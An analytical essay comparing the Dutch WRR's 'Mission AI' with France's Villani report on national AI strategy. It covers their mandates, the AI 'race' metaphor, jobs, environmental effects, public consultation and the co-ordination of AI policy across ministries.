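Documents about national AI policy differ first in who wrote them. A national AI strategy is a government's own plan. The Dutch government had one before the WRR finished its study, the 2019 Strategic Action Plan for AI, which is part of a wider digitalization strategy. A government can also appoint a temporary commission to answer a particular question, as the United States did in 2018 with its National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That commission, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. *Mission AI* comes from the WRR, a standing council that continues its work regardless of what the cabinet thinks of its advice.

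Ministers who write a strategy can fund it, but they are unlikely to say much about their own failures. A temporary commission has the government's attention, though perhaps only until the government changes. A standing council has time and independence, but no minister has promised to act on its findings.

France offers the most useful comparison, because the WRR studied the French administration closely and enough time has passed to see what became of the advice. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) proposed a strategy for France and Europe. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament, six months for the work, from September 2017 to March 2018. Villani described this mission as a prelude to the president's announcement of the national strategy at a later parliamentary hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's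 *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*.

The Dutch cabinet asked the WRR for advice in 2018 but published its own action plan in 2019, two years before it received the council's report. The WRR therefore had to persuade a government that already had a strategy, while Villani could shape one that had not yet been written.

| | WRR | Villani |
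|---|---|---|
| Author and mandate | Standing independent council, at the government's request | Member of parliament, appointed by the prime minister for six months |
| Opening question | How do societies absorb a technology like electricity? | Is there room for France and Europe beside the United States and China? |
| Main goal | Embedding AI in society over the long term | Independence, through data, research and four chosen industries |
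| Regulation | A broad legislative agenda that also covers surveillance and concentrated power | European data protection, audits of algorithms, and temporary exemptions for experiments |
| Security and foreign policy | "AI diplomacy", and defence against information war and exported surveillance | Defence as a priority sector, control over data, and industrial partnership with Germany |
| Public involvement | Support for civil society and feedback from the people affected | An online consultation and an ethics committee open to society |
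| Advanced-AI risk | Calls a takeover unrealistic and human-level AI distant | Sets existential threats aside as speculative |

### Independence now or embedding over decades

Villani's main worry is that France and Europe will end up using AI that others have designed. He repeats a French parliamentary report's description of them as "cybercolonies" and gives evidence that France depends on American companies. In one month, American platforms received almost 80 per cent of visits to France's 25 most popular websites. The education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft, and the internal security service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

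His remedy is an active state that would serve as a trusted third party when companies pool their data and, in some cases, force them to publish data of public interest. He would concentrate support on health, transport, the environment and defence, where he thinks France has strengths and the public has a stake. He also proposes creating a network of research institutes, providing a supercomputer for AI researchers, and at least doubling starting salaries in public research.

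The WRR shares Villani's worry about dependence and advises the Dutch government to secure control over core digital facilities in critical fields, building them itself if necessary. But the WRR treats dependence as one part of a long adjustment between technology and society, while Villani treats it as the reason to have a strategy.

This difference affects how easily anyone can check the results. Villani wanted to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years, and to raise the share of women on digital courses to 40 per cent by 2020. None of the WRR's eleven recommendations contains a figure or a deadline. The French government also set numerical targets in its strategy. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy asked it to account for every objective, including a plan to win 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for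 embedded AI (AI that runs inside devices) by 2025. A Dutch member of parliament would find it much harder to ask such a question about the WRR's advice, because a government could claim that many different policies promote "AI literacy".

Villani's advice is specific, so it can date quickly. For instance, he reports that experts thought OVH was the only European cloud company that could compete internationally, whereas the WRR's tasks do not depend on any company's success.

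Villani nevertheless devotes a whole part of his report to a long-term problem missing from the WRR's recommendations, AI's effect on the environment. He calls for more efficient chips, a cleaner cloud industry and a public calculator for comparing the environmental effects of digital products. He also warns that the world's need for data storage could exceed the available production of silicon by 2040. The WRR made no recommendation about AI's electricity use.

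The two reports also differ on how to prepare for changes at work. The WRR considers the fear of mass redundancy unfounded and concentrates on training people to use AI. Villani thinks the effect on jobs is very uncertain, so he proposes a permanent public laboratory to forecast changes and test ways of retraining the workers most at risk. French companies contribute to training according to their payroll, so a small software firm could transform an entire industry and pay almost nothing towards retraining the people it displaces. To address this, he suggests negotiations across the whole chain of companies involved. His plan would be useful even if the fears proved exaggerated, while the WRR's advice depends more on AI affecting jobs as earlier technologies did.

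Villani also did more to consult the public. Thousands of people contributed through an online platform run by Parlement & Citoyens, a non-partisan organization, and his report included short stories by two science-fiction writers. The WRR made engagement one of its five tasks, but its preface lists only interviews with experts, some of them from civil society, and no open consultation. Villani's method reaches people whom researchers would not think to interview, though those who answer an online consultation are unlikely to be typical of the population.

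The reports differ mainly in how much effort they put into dismissing the dangers of advanced AI. Villani blames fiction and Silicon Valley for the "myth of Singularity", the idea that machines will soon far surpass people, and turns to the algorithms already in daily use. The WRR at least examines the arguments. But neither Villani's summary nor the WRR's list of recommendations proposes monitoring progress towards human-level AI, which would have been an easy precaution in case they were wrong.

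### Is there an AI race?

Villani writes of a "worldwide artificial intelligence race" and even an "AI war", and says the large platforms have already won the first battle, over personal data. Sheikh and colleagues question this language in chapter 9, where they discuss other countries' plans.

*Mission AI* counts more than 60 national AI strategies since 2017 and finds that most aim mainly to make the country more competitive. It cites a comparison by the Canadian researcher Tim Dutton in which research, talent and industrial policy are the most common themes. Ethics appears fairly often, but usually in general terms. The report most favours strategies that build on something particular to the country, such as Germany's plan to use AI in its heavy industry and Japan's to use it partly in caring for an ageing population. It also treats France as a model, because its centralized health records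 give it data that many countries lack. The chapter describes governments' plans but does not examine whether any of them worked, and most were too recent to assess in 2021.

The authors then give four reasons why "race" is a poor description of economic competition in AI. A race has one winner, but countries that did not invent electricity still benefited from it. Runners share a finishing line, whereas countries have different goals: Canada has concentrated on fundamental research, while others have chosen particular industries. The metaphor also makes protecting rights look like a handicap, although people may be more willing to buy technology they trust. Finally, they repeat the book's familiar point that export controls tend to backfire, since American restrictions on chip sales may encourage China to build its own chip industry.

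Their best point is about the spread of AI. A country may have the world's leading laboratory while most of its hospitals and small firms hardly use AI, and a ranking of laboratories would not show this. Sheikh and colleagues add that a very large share of the people who work on electricity and computer systems do repairs and maintenance, so a country needs many workers besides inventors. France has since moved in this direction. The second phase of its strategy, from 2023 to 2025, aimed to spread AI and had a separate budget line for adoption by companies, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), the national auditor.

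The claim that one country's gain need not be another's loss is weaker, and "Mission AI" itself gives some counterexamples. American success with self-driving cars could badly damage the German car industry. New German professorships could draw researchers away from Dutch universities, although a Dutch study had found no net loss so far. The American manufacturer John Deere obtains data on Dutch farming through the machines it sells in the Netherlands. These examples show that countries compete for some things that only one of them can have, though they don't prove that there is a single race.

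Sheikh and colleagues accept the race metaphor for national security, because a military advantage for one country is a disadvantage for its rivals. As evidence that others agree, they report that online hits for "AI arms race" rose from fewer than 300 before 2016 to 50,000 in 2018, but this shows only that the phrase had become popular. A larger problem for their position is that security is hard to separate from the economy. In the same chapter, they describe how the two have merged in disputes over the Chinese company Huawei, and explain that a delivery drone and an armed one can use almost the same software. A government that believes it is in a military race will therefore also restrict trade in civilian technology, even if the economic case for co-operation is sound.

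Villani's position is closer to the WRR's than his vocabulary suggests. He says Europe does not need its own Google, observes that the leading countries have developed AI in radically different ways, and regards strict data protection as an advantage. He wants to co-operate with Germany first, and sees Italy and Switzerland as possible partners. The WRR suggests working with Canada, South Korea or Singapore on particular issues. Villani's smaller group would probably agree more easily on an industrial project, but rules and technical standards need the wider support that the WRR has in mind.

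### A co-ordinator in Paris and a centre in The Hague

In both reports, the administrative problem is that AI concerns nearly every ministry, so none is clearly in charge of it. Both also use Britain as an example, which had created an Office for Artificial Intelligence under two departments. The WRR wrote that only the United Arab Emirates had a ministry for AI, and did not recommend copying it.

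The WRR instead proposed a co-ordination centre that would bring government bodies together and be a contact point for the European Union. The centre would publish an annual survey of AI in the Netherlands for parliament to review. It would also help carry out the other recommendations, for example by developing a licence for civil servants who use AI. It would belong to one or more ministries but work independently, with a council of outside experts to advise it.

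The centre would have no power to make policy, at least at first, so the WRR also wanted a ministerial subcommittee that could act quickly on the centre's findings. The WRR expected European law to force the government to act too, since the draft AI Act required each country to name a supervisory authority. But complying with the act would not by itself create the centre the WRR wanted, because a supervisor's job is to enforce the law, not to help ministries learn from one another.

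Villani had proposed a single senior official who would work under a digital minister attached to the prime minister and have a network of contacts in the ministries. About thirty specialists in the government's central digital directorate would advise departments and build trial systems. Volunteers from outside government would form an "AI reserve", modelled on the reserves for cyber defence, to give opinions on matters such as predictive policing.

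The French plan gave the centre of government more leverage than the WRR's proposal did. France's digital directorate already received notice of large computing projects and could veto those costing more than €9 million. Villani wanted to lower the thresholds for its involvement in AI. A Dutch ministry could have ignored the centre the WRR proposed unless the subcommittee intervened.

The Dutch cabinet rejected the proposed centre and gave its role to a commission on digitalization. France did create the proposed post of national co-ordinator, and Bertrand Pailhès held it when he appeared at the hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, where Villani introduced the discussion. Sheikh and colleagues list Pailhès, who was by then at the French data protection authority, among the people they interviewed. They could have learned from him how such a post works, but their survey of foreign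 institutions does not mention the post.

France also later acquired a body similar to the WRR's ministerial subcommittee, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle. Its *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), issued for a meeting on 6 February that year, opens with an editorial by the prime minister and puts investment in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The title, "Making France an AI power", shows that Villani's concern with national strength had lasted.

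These arrangements have not solved the problem. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes found that the governance of French AI policy was still complex, despite some improvements and several cases of successful co-ordination with other national programmes. Its overall verdict was not hostile, since the subtitle of the full report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), refers to consolidating the policy's successes and widening its scope. The deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale points to a more basic weakness. In it, the deputy says that nobody held the co-ordinator's post for eight months, and asks which strategic decisions the government delayed or failed to take as a result.

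The French experience supports the WRR's view that AI policy needs co-ordination, and gives some reason to prefer a staffed centre to a post that depends on one person. It gives less reason to expect a ministerial committee to keep policy coherent, because France had both a co-ordinator's post and a committee by 2025 and its auditors still found the system complicated.
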